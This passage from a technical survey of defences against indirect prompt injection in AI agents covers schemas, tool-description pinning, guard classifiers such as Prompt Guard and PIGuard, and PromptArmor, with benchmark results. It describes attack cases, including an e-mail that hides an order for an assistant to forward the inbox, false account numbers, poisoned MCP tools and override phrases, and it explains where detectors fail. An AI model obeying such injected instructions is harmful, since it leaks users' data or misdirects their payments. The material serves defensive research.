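In case A, none of the fields can hold the instruction to forward the inbox. If the supplier sends invoices in a fixed electronic format, ordinary code can copy out the three values. If the invoice is an ordinary e-mail, a model has to find them, and the hidden instruction might take over that model. The model could then return wrong values, but it couldn't pass the instruction on to the agent with the send-mail tool.

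The false account number in case B passes every one of these checks. It may come from the supplier's real address in a short message with no hidden text, and it has the expected eight digits. Eight digits hold about 27 bits, which is far too little for an instruction but enough to identify any account. Catching the false number requires another fixed rule, a policy check that compares it with the company's supplier record and holds the payment if they differ. E-mails must not be able to change that record, or an attacker could first send a message announcing new bank details and then send the invoice.

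The company could also drop the account number from the schema and always take it from the record. The e-mail would then determine only which known supplier to pay and how much, and the company could check the amount against the purchase order. But the company would no longer notice when the account number in the e-mail differs from the one in the record, which is good evidence of fraud. With either rule, an employee has to handle new suppliers and genuine changes of bank.

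### Letting a model extract the fields

Writing a schema for each kind of tool result takes work, and a general assistant may receive results that nobody planned for. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, have a language model do this while the agent runs. Tools often return more than the agent needs. For example, an agent that wants someone's e-mail address may also receive a phone number, a postal address and a comments field that an attacker can write in. The paper's ParseData module removes the unneeded data in three steps.

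1. When the agent chooses a tool call, the program asks the model which data it expects back, in what format and within what limits.
2. The tool runs, and the program gives the model the result with the list from step 1. The model has to ignore any instructions in the result and return only the listed values.
3. The agent receives those values and never sees the full result.

This resembles a schema but lacks its guarantee, because the model both writes the format for each call and applies it, after reading the attacker's text. If the user wants a summary of an e-mail, the model needs the whole message, and any injection comes with it. For such cases Yu and colleagues added CheckTool, which shows the content to the model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If it does, the program either rejects the content or asks the model to delete the words that triggered the call.

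They tested both modules in AgentDojo with three open models and three attack templates. The four baselines were a trained classifier that detects injections, repeating the user's request after each tool result, marking tool results with delimiters, and having a model select the necessary tools in advance. The table gives utility without an attack, then the attack success rate under the strongest template, both as percentages. The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent carried out the injected action.

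| Defence | gpt-oss-120b | llama-3.1-70b | qwen3-32b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 / 26.5 | 49 / 22.2 | 84 / 29.8 |
| Trained classifier | 39 / 4.1 | 34 / 5.3 | 37 / 6.3 |
| Repeated user request | 69 / 14.8 | 55 / 11.8 | 77 / 16.9 |
| Delimiters | 70 / 23.3 | 51 / 13.2 | 80 / 25.1 |
| Tools selected in advance | 65 / 5.7 | 44 / 5.6 | 72 / 7.9 |
| ParseData alone | 55 / 4.5 | 38 / 1.7 | 64 / 2.0 |
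| ParseData, then CheckTool | 48 / 0.5 | 29 / 0.0 | 45 / 0.1 |
| CheckTool, then ParseData | 44 / 0.3 | 28 / 0.2 | 37 / 0.0 |

The two modules together nearly eliminated these attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. With qwen3-32b, it completed 84% of tasks without a defence and 45% or 37% with both modules, depending on their order. Yu and colleagues call the modules' utility competitive, though only the trained classifier lost a comparable amount. CheckTool caused much of the loss on qwen3-32b because the model often misclassified ordinary data as a trigger and deleted it. ParseData alone looks like a better trade-off for that model. Selecting tools in advance preserved still more utility but let through more attacks.

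The averages that Yu and colleagues emphasise are lower than the figures in the table because they include a no-attack condition, counted as zero, alongside the three attack templates. Undefended gpt-oss-120b, for example, has an average attack success rate of 7.9%, compared with 26.5% under the strongest template. The averages therefore understate the danger, although they rank the defences in almost the same order, with one neighbouring pair swapped for each model.

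Oddly, with CheckTool first, qwen3-32b completed more tasks under the strongest attack (49%) than without an attack (37%). Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra processing causes mistakes when there is nothing to remove. AgentDojo also computes the no-attack figure over user tasks and the under-attack figure over pairs of user and injection tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

All three templates are static attacks, so the study doesn't show how well the modules would work against an attacker who adapts to them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge another gap, which they call parameter hijacking. In their example, a user asks the agent to send a payment to a doctor. The agent looks up the doctor's e-mail address and finds the attacker's in its place. It then calls the right tool with a well-formed value, and the payment goes to the wrong person. This is case B, and ParseData accepts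 the value, as a plain schema would.

### Pinning tool descriptions

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server supplies both the tools and their descriptions, so the descriptions need checking like any other input. Hiding instructions in a description is known as tool poisoning. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) credits practitioners with first drawing attention to it.

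A provider can change a tool's description after a user has read it and approved the tool. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing MCP tools, calls a malicious change of this kind a rug pull. It explains that MCP clients typically don't refetch and verify the complete definition before each call, so a changed tool stays approved if its name is the same. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also reports that current clients don't alert users when a definition changes.

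Pinning detects changes to a tool's definition after the user has approved it. When the user approves a tool, the program stores a hash of its name, description and schema. A hash is a short value, computed from a text, that in practice changes whenever the text does. Before each use, the program hashes the current definition and compares the two values. If they differ, it blocks the tool until someone approves the new version. This guarantees that the model reads the description that someone approved, but it can't show that the original was harmless. It also blocks the tool after a spelling correction, just as it would after an attack.

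Without pinning, an organisation has to decide which tools to re-audit and when. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the descriptions in an MCP registry, a public directory of servers, for 89 days. Prioritising entries that had changed before missed some of what needed checking. The study proposes tying each approval to the exact content and periodically checking the rest. It covers only the registry's text, so it does not measure how often the live tools change.

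A tool's code can also change while its description stays the same. If a supplier-lookup tool starts returning false account numbers, its definition will still match the stored hash. *ProbeID* (2026) examines checking a tool's behavior at the time of use instead. In a trial with 18 real servers, ten gave the same results in three passes, so a later change in their behavior would be easy to notice. Others varied for harmless reasons, such as a weather server with new readings or a documentation server whose search rankings shifted.

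Digital signatures have a similar limitation. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* points out that a signature on a software release proves who published those exact files, but is just as valid if they include a malicious routine or a compromised component.

### Missing checks in a real agent

All these checks are familiar from ordinary software, yet developers of agents often leave them out. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on the user's computer with access to files, the command line, the browser and stored credentials. They collected the 602 security advisories the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026 and recovered the vulnerable code for 446 of them.

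The largest group, 77 advisories, involved ways to bypass an authorisation check. Another 31 involved file paths that led outside the permitted folder, and 30 allowed an attacker to insert commands. Seventeen concerned resource exhaustion, a class that includes missing size checks and parsers without limits. In one case, the program inserted the uncleaned name of the working folder into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Anyone who could name that folder could write into the most trusted part of the context window. Folder names are easy to overlook as inputs, and a filter on e-mails and web pages would not check them.

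Sixteen advisories concerned incomplete denylists, which name what to block and admit everything else. Zhang and colleagues found these especially hard to detect, because code with an entry missing from its list looks the same as correct code. This is a good argument for allowlists, because somebody complains when a missing entry blocks something harmless, whereas a gap in a denylist may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

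Zhang and colleagues also wrote rules for two code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, and tested them on 217 advisories held back until the rules were finished. The new rules raised Semgrep's detection rate from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%, compared with the scanners' standard rules. The scoring was generous, since any warning in a file that the repair had changed counted as a detection. On OpenClaw's code as of June, the new rules produced over 7,000 warnings. A single reviewer examined 50 and judged six to be real, a precision of 12%. One of the rules that fired most often flags data parsed without a size limit, and the reviewer judged none of its warnings in that sample to be real.

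The audit covers only flaws that one project disclosed, so it can't show how common such flaws are in other agents. There is some evidence from tool servers, where an analysis by Hasan and colleagues, cited in *Same Name, Different Server*, found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a set of security tests for such servers, attributes many failures to missing validation on the server, fields that accept any destination, and policies stated only in a tool's description. If a send-mail tool's description limits recipients to company addresses but its recipient field accepts any address, the tool will still forward the inbox to the attacker in case A.

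## Guard classifiers that score content before the agent reads it

A guard classifier is a model that scores how likely each piece of content is to be an attack. Developers train it on thousands of examples to distinguish content that contains instructions to the agent from content that doesn't, because they can't write that distinction as a fixed rule. In the invoice example, the program would run the fixed checks on the supplier's e-mail, pass the cleaned text to the classifier, and let the agent read it only if the score was low enough.

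### From text to score to decision

Most guard classifiers with published designs are encoders, small language models that read a passage and output labels instead of writing text. An encoder cannot carry out instructions, so it cannot obey an injection it is checking, as a general language model might. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) uses an encoder as its guard for this reason. An attacker can still try to make an encoder produce the wrong score.

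The screening has four steps:

1. The program splits the text into chunks. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the documentation for one such classifier, the model reads at most 512 tokens at a time. That is about 2,000 characters, so a long contract may need dozens of chunks.
2. The classifier gives each chunk a score between 0 and 1. In a sample from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a greeting scores 0.001 and an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions scores 1.000.
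3. The program compares each score with a threshold that the developer has chosen. In the simplest design, one chunk above the threshold is enough to flag the whole item.
4. If the program flags an item, it can block it, stop the agent, remove the suspicious words, or record the alarm and carry on. It passes everything else to the agent.

Splitting a text into chunks increases the risk of a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, it will flag 9.6% of harmless documents that are ten chunks long. Not splitting is worse, though. The sample code in Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* cuts text off after 512 tokens, so a developer who copies it without adding a splitting step leaves the rest of a long e-mail unchecked.

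Raising the threshold reduces both the number of attacks the classifier detects and the number of harmless items it flags. Developers often summarise a classifier by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. A high AUC can hide poor detection at thresholds that flag few harmless items. Meta's first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 but detected only 21.2% of attacks when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model has an AUC of 0.998 and detected 97.5% at the same false positive rate. Meta measured this on a private set of direct jailbreaks, in which a user tries to override a model's safety rules, so the 97.5% figure does not measure detection of instructions hidden in e-mails.

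Model Armor, a screening service for Google's cloud customers, has three sensitivity settings instead of a numerical threshold. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the strictest setting flags content with even a slight sign of an attack, and the most lenient flags only near-certain cases. Google Cloud says the strictest setting may suit prompt injection, where a missed attack can do serious damage. But for a first deployment it recommends the middle setting, or the most lenient one for Gemini Enterprise, to avoid false alarms. It also suggests starting in a mode that only logs alarms, so that customers can see what the filter would have blocked.

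### Training data and trigger words

A training set consists of harmless text and known attacks, each with the correct label. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that attacks score higher and harmless text scores lower. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) describes this process in unusual detail. Developers of earlier classifiers had mostly released their models without the training data, so Li and Liu assembled their own set of 61,089 harmless samples and 15,666 injections, drawing on 20 public datasets. Because some formats that attackers use, such as CSV files, were rare in the public data, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 435 of the samples in 17 formats, including e-mail, web pages and log files.

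A model trained this way can learn to rely on any feature that separates the two groups, even one unrelated to the writer's intent. The word "ignore" is more common in known injections than in ordinary requests, so a model that reacts to the word alone will classify many training examples correctly. It will also flag harmless requests that contain the word. Li and Liu gave Protect AI's classifier a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning, and the classifier flagged it as an injection. The model had put most of its attention, the weight it gives to each word, on "ignore".

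The NotInject test set measures how well classifiers recognize harmless text that contains words common in attacks. To build it, researchers ranked words by frequency in attacks and in harmless text, and selected those that ranked much higher in attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three human evaluators removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and people checked the results. Four open-source classifiers, including those from Protect AI and Meta, each judged fewer than 60% of these sentences correctly.

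Li and Liu's remedy starts by feeding the trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flags reveals a bias. GPT-4o-mini then writes 1,000 harmless samples using random combinations of the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu retrain the classifier from scratch with these samples added.

Their results also show that more attack examples can make a classifier worse at recognising harmless text. Adding the 435 samples in rare formats raised attack detection from 70.2% to 76.0% but lowered accuracy on NotInject from 75.2% to 64.3%. With the remedy, the classifier detected 77.4% of attacks and judged 87.3% of NotInject correctly. Retraining from scratch was important, because training the existing model further brought NotInject accuracy to only 68.1%.

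The test probably overstates their classifier's performance. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the NotInject sentences and the extra training sentences in the same way, so the classifier was trained on text much like the test. Li and Liu also acknowledge that NotInject may not represent specialised fields such as healthcare and finance, and invoices fall under finance.

Meta addressed the problem differently in Prompt Guard 2, by adding a penalty to the training loss that discourages the model from fitting the harmless training examples too closely. Meta says this greatly reduces false alarms on unfamiliar text. The first version also had a label for any text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, which Meta dropped because it found this aim "too broad to be useful". Prompt Guard 2 flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, so a polite request to forward an inbox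 may not count.

### Five detectors compared

Anyone can download and run Protect AI's classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard, and Li and Liu's classifier. Li and Liu's is now called PIGuard, as it is in the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). All three use versions of DeBERTa, an encoder from Microsoft, and each needs about 60 billion arithmetic operations per item.

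The following figures come from Li and Liu's tests, which used the first version of Prompt Guard and static attacks from two public collections.

| Classifier | Time per item | Ordinary harmless text flagged | Harmless text with trigger words flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16 ms | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 15 ms | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
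| PIGuard (then InjecGuard) | 15 ms | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

Prompt Guard 1 detected the most attacks because it flagged nearly everything. PIGuard offers the best balance, but it flagged one in seven ordinary harmless texts, too many for a filter that reads every e-mail. Its average accuracy across the three kinds of text is about 20 percentage points higher than that of Protect AI's classifier, which Li and Liu report as a relative improvement of 30.8%. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, had a slightly higher average than PIGuard but took 7.9 seconds per item.

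A classifier's results also depend heavily on who chose the test. Protect AI reports that its classifier detected 99.7% of attacks in 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not trained on, about twice the rate that Li and Liu found. The classifier handles only English and isn't meant to detect jailbreaks, so a different mix of attacks could explain much of the gap.

Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes. The larger has 86 million parameters in its main network and works in several languages, while the smaller has 22 million and works best in English. On an Nvidia A100 data-centre processor, the larger model takes 92 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens and the smaller takes 19. Meta reports the same 92 milliseconds for Prompt Guard 1, but Li and Liu measured 15 milliseconds, so speeds from different tests are not comparable.

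Meta also compared classifiers in AgentDojo, allowing each to reduce the agent's utility by 3%. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model prevented 81.2% of attacks, compared with 78.4% for the smaller one, 67.6% for Prompt Guard 1 and 22.2% for Protect AI's classifier. This test is more useful than measuring accuracy on a list of prompts, because it shows how much security a developer can get for a given loss of utility. However, Meta was testing its own products, and AgentDojo's attacks are fairly explicit instructions, which Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect.

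Mozilla.ai, which provides a common interface to many guard models, tested Prompt Guard 2 and published the results in *Prompt Guard*. The model flagged 3.2% of the harmless sentences in NotInject and detected 97% of the attacks in Gandalf, a collection from an online game about tricking a model. On a dataset from the company deepset, its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.24. If every alarm was correct, the model found about 13% of the attacks. The model's narrow definition of an attack probably explains both the low number of false alarms and the poor result on deepset's data.

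Google's Model Armor and Microsoft's Prompt Shields are hosted services, so customers send them text instead of running a model themselves. Model Armor can also screen PDFs, office documents and some images. Google Cloud limits injection screening to 65,536 tokens, 128 times as much as the encoders process at once. In blocking mode, Model Armor returns a verdict when it detects a violation, and the customer's program does the blocking. This resembles the split between decision and enforcement points in the NIST model. Google Cloud gives no detection rates in its overview and tells customers to test the filters on their own examples.

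Microsoft made Prompt Shields generally available in September 2024 for both direct and indirect attacks (Shao, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA*). Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* describes it as a fine-tuned model that works in real time. Prompt Shields returns a separate yes-or-no verdict for each document, according to Mozilla.ai's *Azure Prompt Shields guardrail*, which also warns that adaptive attacks can get past detectors of this kind. Microsoft later added Spotlighting, which marks the difference between trusted and untrusted input.

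Model Armor has changed most visibly in 2026. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* for June list a third version of its filters, with better accuracy and fewer false alarms on prompt injection, but give no figures. In September, Google Cloud added a preview of exclusion rules, which let customers list words and patterns that shouldn't trigger the filter. A company whose invoices regularly cause false alarms could use an exclusion rule, but a rule written too broadly might also let attacks through. In August, Meta's developer documentation still listed Prompt Guard 2 as the current version.

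### Why most alarms are false

Like Khodayari and colleagues' keyword filter, a classifier that is right 99% of the time raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one item in 10,000 is an attack, and the classifier detects 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. A million items would produce these results:

| | Attacks | Harmless items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
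| Passed | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general, if p is the share of items that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Catching more attacks would hardly help. Even if the classifier caught all 100, only 0.99% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless items, roughly a hundredth of the rate in the example.

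Vendors' tests can hide this problem because they contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. Protect AI reports that 91.6% of its classifier's alarms were correct in the test of 20,000 prompts. Its other figures imply that about half of those prompts were attacks and that the false positive rate was about 9%. If one item in 10,000 were an attack, the same classifier would raise about 93,000 false alarms per million items, and only 0.1% of its alarms would be correct.

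A base rate of one in 10,000 may be too high for the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found a rate of eight pages in a million. At that rate, a classifier with 95% detection and a 1% false positive rate would be right in about 0.08% of its alarms. The base rate could be much higher for a mailbox that an attacker has singled out.

False alarms interrupt the user's work. Suppose the office assistant reads 40 harmless items during a task, and the program stops it whenever the classifier flags one. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. With a rate of 0.1%, it would be 3.9%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because items in one task often share a subject and vocabulary. A security analyst who reads articles about prompt injection might be interrupted often, while a colleague in accounts rarely is.

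In an extreme case on AgentDojo, Das and colleagues stopped the agent whenever Sentinel, a prompt injection detector, raised an alarm. With GPT-4o as the agent and no attacks, utility fell from 69.1% to 7.2%. A higher threshold would probably have saved many of the lost tasks but missed some attacks.

Developers can reduce false alarms by sending flagged items to a slower, more accurate check. In the example with a million items, only 10,094 would need a second check. If that check also had 95% detection and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors were unrelated to the first classifier's, it would confirm about 90 attacks and leave about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, the two checks are likely to make some of the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on the same public datasets.

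### Removing instructions instead of blocking

A false alarm does less damage if the guard removes a few words and lets the agent continue. CommandSans, a guard built by Das and colleagues, scores each token separately and deletes those it classifies as part of an instruction to an AI system. It doesn't try to decide whether the instruction is malicious, on the principle that data should not contain any instructions for the agent.

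The training data depends on distinguishing instructions to an AI from instructions to a person. One example is a letter with instructions for its human recipient to post an application and make a payment, followed by a note with orders for the recipient's e-mail assistant. Only the orders in the note are labelled as an instruction. GPT-4 labelled 4,000 samples this way from two public datasets, one on tool use and one on following instructions. Das and colleagues checked 100 samples in each labelling run and found that, on average, fewer than 5% were wrong. They then trained an encoder with 279 million parameters. They trained a second version, CommandSans*, on the same data plus 5,431 artificial tool results containing known injections.

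Das and colleagues tested both versions in AgentDojo with one of its standard static attacks. The next table gives utility without an attack, then the attack success rate, both as percentages. The third row is a control, a model that also removes tokens but that they trained to recognise malicious injections instead of all instructions to an AI.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
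|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 / 34.7 | 88.7 / 5.0 | 79.4 / 16.0 |
| Sentinel, stopping the agent | 7.2 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 0.0 | 9.3 / 0.0 |
| Removal of malicious injections | 79.4 / 21.9 | 86.6 / 5.0 | 74.2 / 13.9 |
| CommandSans | 74.2 / 5.8 | 84.5 / 1.2 | 68.0 / 2.5 |
| CommandSans* | 77.3 / 3.5 | 84.5 / 0.7 | 74.2 / 0.8 |

The control suggests that looking for any instruction to an AI works much better than looking for malicious ones. Removal also preserved most of the agent's utility. Das and colleagues report no significant loss, which fits the GPT-4o results, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro the basic version completed 11 fewer of the 97 tasks. Some of that drop may be chance, since GPT-4o completed five to ten more tasks with removal than without it, for no obvious reason.

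Other benchmarks show how much a detector's success depends on the wording of the attacks. Sentinel reduced the attack success rate from 46.4% to 0.9% on a set of attacks that open with a familiar override phrase. On SEP, which places ordinary questions and instructions inside data, Sentinel only reduced the rate from 68.3% to 67.5%, whereas CommandSans reduced it to 8.8%. On questions about computer code, CommandSans only reduced the rate from 35.5% to 35.0%. It removed the instructions but left the malicious code that came with them.

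In case B, CommandSans would also leave the false account number in place, along with any request to a human reader to pay it. In case A, it would try to delete the order to forward the inbox and keep the rest of the e-mail, so the assistant could still pay the invoice. In a trial, a few expert attackers found ways around the filter.

Removal can also delete text the user wanted. A programmer might keep a file of instructions for a coding assistant, but CommandSans would treat that file like any other tool result. *PARSE* (2026) suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that CommandSans might also mistake formal language, such as "shall" in a contract, for instructions. A deletion from a contract would be hard for the user to notice because the agent never sees the missing words and can't report them.

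SONAR, a method from *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), removes whole sentences. It compares untrusted content with the trusted instructions using natural language inference, which estimates whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. The paper reports attack success rates near zero with little added delay. Unlike CommandSans, SONAR takes some account of the agent's assigned task.

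### The same sentence in two different tasks

A classifier that receives an e-mail but not the user's request must give the e-mail the same score whatever the user asked for. Suppose the e-mail contains the sentence "Please send the March invoices to our auditor." If the user asked the assistant to handle the auditor's requests, sending the invoices is part of the job. If the user asked only for a summary of the morning's mail, the same sentence could be an attempt to make the assistant leak documents.

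More training can't solve this, because the text doesn't contain the information that separates attacks from harmless e-mails. If the sentence appears in 100 identical e-mails, the user's task might make it an attack in 20 of them. Flagging the e-mails would then raise 80 false alarms and passing them would miss 20 attacks, so no threshold produces fewer than 20 errors.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about actions. An agent may send an e-mail because the user wanted it or because of an instruction in a document, so the paper concludes that screening content is not enough. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that attackers can disguise an instruction as part of a routine business procedure. In its experiments, many defences stopped nearly all attacks in familiar wording but offered limited protection against these disguised instructions.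 Both papers use these arguments to support their own systems, which examine the agent's actions, but the arguments hold whether or not those systems work.

Splitting text into chunks removes still more context. A security tutorial may quote an attack and explain it a page later, so a classifier that reads 512 tokens at a time could receive the quotation without the explanation. Model Armor accepts longer texts, but it evaluates each prompt and response separately, with no record of the conversation. It may therefore misclassify an instruction whose meaning depends on an earlier message, either missing a harmful one or flagging a harmless one.

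Developers can give a classifier some of the missing information through training. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) reports far fewer missed attacks and false alarms from a detector trained on examples that take the application's context into account, tested on its own datasets of this kind. A company could train a classifier on its own invoices, and Meta recommends such additional training for Prompt Guard. This teaches the classifier what is normal for an application, but not what a particular user has asked for. To use that information, the guard has to read the request alongside the content and judge how they relate. This is a harder problem, and a reason to use a general language model instead of a small classifier.

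Even the user's full request is sometimes not enough to tell whether an instruction came from an attacker. He et al. give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. The attacker only has to add an item that looks like the others, because the user has authorised the agent to carry out whatever the list contains. He et al. exclude this case from the attacks their own defence tries to prevent.

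## Security agents that read untrusted content

A developer can use a general language model as a guard by giving it instructions and the content to check, without training it on examples of attacks. The guard has the same weakness as the language model it protects, but its task is narrower because it only has to report on the text, while the agent has to use the text to complete a task.

### What the guard reads and returns

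The simplest guard is a language model prompted to decide whether each item contains injected instructions. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, in this way. It wrongly flagged 89% to 100% of harmless texts, depending on the kind of text, which makes it useless as a guard. Larger models do far better, but the result shows that prompting a language model is not enough in itself.

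A guard that reads only the content has the same blind spot as a classifier, so some designs also give it the user's task. One such design, the "tool-output firewall" in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), uses a guard model to clean each tool result before the agent reads it. The guard is instructed to remove any injection that would make the agent do something unrelated to the user's task. It could therefore keep an e-mailed request to send invoices to the auditor if the request relates to that task, and remove it otherwise.

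Knowing the task helps less when the user has told the agent to follow a document, as in the to-do list example. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 defences of all kinds and judged that 34 cannot handle tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads. Most of these defences treat the user's request as the only legitimate source of instructions.

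The guard can return a verdict, and the program then passes or blocks the whole item. It can also return a cleaned text. The firewall's guard returns a brief explanation, a safe-or-unsafe flag and a sanitised version of the tool result, which the agent reads. *No More, No Less* (2026), which reuses the firewall to protect command-line agents, reports that this guard alone brought attack success rates close to zero on AgentDojo and two other benchmarks while preserving most of the agent's utility.

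The third form is extracted data. *VIGIL* (2026) applies it to tool descriptions. Its guard keeps the factual description of what a tool does and its parameter documentation, and deletes commands, recommendations, prohibitions and words of obligation such as "must". This resembles the principle behind CommandSans, that data should contain no instructions to the agent. The rules for what to keep and what to delete can conflict. For example, a parameter's documentation may properly say that a date must have a certain format, and the model then has to decide which rule to apply.

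### Flexibility, cost and delay

Developers can change a security agent by editing its prompt, whereas a classifier needs new examples and retraining. Such edits can have large effects. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, lacked knowledge of the term "prompt injection". Adding a definition written by GPT-4.1 cut the share of attacks it missed as a guard from 60.2% to 15.7%. But the share of harmless tool results it flagged rose from 0.06% to 11.2%, a tradeoff similar to lowering a classifier's threshold. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did equally well with either wording.

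This flexibility requires an extra call to a language model for every item. Of the 41 defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 18 rely heavily on an additional language model and only five on a small trained one. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a check with Mistral-7B took 1.6 seconds, which they call minor because the main model took 15.3 seconds per task. If an agent read 40 items one after another, these checks would add 64 seconds, or over five minutes at the 7.9 seconds that Li and Liu measured for GPT-4o. A classifier that needs 15 milliseconds per item would add 0.6 seconds.

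A guard takes longer the more it has to write, because language models produce text one token at a time. It can return a one-word verdict quickly, but to return a cleaned copy of a ten-page contract it has to write out nearly the whole contract, and the user pays for every token.

*Engineering trust*, a Help Net Security article by a practitioner who led security for Fitbit's AI health coach, argues for putting a dedicated defensive model in front of the agent. According to the article, engineers and managers usually object to the delay this adds, so it recommends a small, fast model such as Protect AI's DeBERTa classifier. This solves the delay, but the classifier can't take the user's task into account as a general model can.

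### PromptArmor: finding and deleting the injected text

PromptArmor uses an off-the-shelf model as its guard and places it between the tools and the agent. It works in four steps:

1. The program sends the guard a tool result and asks whether it contains an injected prompt.
2. If the guard answers yes, it also copies out the injected passage.
3. The program searches the original for the words of that passage in the same order, allowing any characters between them. The guard's copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, so an exact search would miss it.
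4. The program deletes the match and gives the agent the rest.

Shi and colleagues say the guard can also notice an instruction that doesn't fit the user's task, even if its wording isn't suspicious. In case A, PromptArmor should keep the invoice, so the assistant can still pay it, and delete the order to forward the inbox. Case B has no injected instruction to find.

PromptArmor was tested on AgentDojo's 629 security cases, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and four static attack texts. The attack success rate is strict because it counts an attacker's goal as reached if any of the four texts worked. The next table gives percentages. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack without also carrying out the injected task.

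| Guard | Harmless results flagged | Attacks missed | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3 | 54.5 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-3.5 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 51.4 | 6.8 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.23 | 68.7 | 0.47 |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 72.0 | 0.00 |
| PromptArmor with o4-mini | 0.34 | 0.47 | 76.4 | 0.08 |
| Protect AI's classifier | 28.4 | 22.0 | 29.7 | 18.9 |
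| DataSentinel | 0.10 | 48.8 | 46.4 | 38.6 |

With the three newer OpenAI models, PromptArmor stopped nearly every attack, and the agent completed more tasks under attack than it did without PromptArmor. The comparison does not include task completion when there is no attack, but the low false positive rates suggest that PromptArmor would reduce it only slightly.

At those rates, most alarms would be false if attacks were as rare as they realistically are. If one item in 10,000 is an attack, about 1.8% of the GPT-4.1 guard's alarms would be real, and about 12.5% of the GPT-4o guard's. In a task with 40 harmless items and independent errors, the GPT-4.1 guard would delete something harmless about one time in five. Deleting harmless text is still better than stopping the whole task, as long as the agent didn't need the deleted words.

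A guard model's accuracy depends heavily on its size. Among the open Qwen3 models, the 0.6-billion-parameter version flagged 62.6% of harmless results. When Shi and colleagues let it reason before answering, it missed 75.7% of attacks instead. The 8-billion version missed 26.6% of attacks without reasoning and 15.8% with it, and the 32-billion version made almost no errors in either case. A company could therefore run an adequate guard on its own hardware, as long as the model is not too small.

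AgentDojo appeared in 2024, before GPT-4.1, so the guard's training data might have included the test. To check, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the first part of each sample and compared its continuation with the real one. Only 3.5% of the continuations were similar enough to count as memorised. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the samples, but it could still have learned the style of the attacks. All four texts use a well-known override phrase or an official-looking heading, and such phrases were common in public discussion long before GPT-4.1.

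An attack without these marks would be a harder test. Shi and colleagues used an automated tool to revise attack texts against the guarded agent, and report a success rate of 0.34%. However, the revised texts succeeded only 37.0% of the time against an agent with no guard, compared with 70.5% for texts the same tool developed against the unguarded agent. The tool seems to have produced weaker attacks when working against the guard, so the 0.34% rate is little evidence of how well the guard would stop a skilled attacker.

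*ToolFence* (2026), which proposes finer control over what tools an agent may use, still uses PromptArmor as a point of comparison. It runs PromptArmor as a preprocessing step in AgentDojo and notes that PromptArmor works with any agent because it leaves the agent's model unchanged.

### DataSentinel: a secret key as a tripwire

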